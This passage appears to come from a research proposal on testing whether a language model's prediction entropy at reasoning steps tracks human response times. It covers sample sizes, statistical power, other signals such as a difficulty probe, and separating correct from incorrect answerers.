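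- **Kind of step.** Comparing only numbers with numbers, and only connectives with connectives, would show whether entropy tracks human time within each kind.

Such a test need not be very large. In the study of short stories, about 30 people answered each item. If individual times at a step typically vary by a factor of 1.65, researchers who timed 30 different people at each of two steps would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 45% difference in average time. If the same people completed many steps, researchers could detect smaller differences by comparing each person's times across steps.

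Researchers could test other signals on the same steps, including the probe trained on human difficulty ratings and the layer at which a prediction settles. They could also separate people who got a step right from those who got it wrong, because a quick response can mean that the step was easy, that the person gave up, or that they overlooked the problem. Someone who answers "408 seats" without noticing the shorter front row may not slow down.
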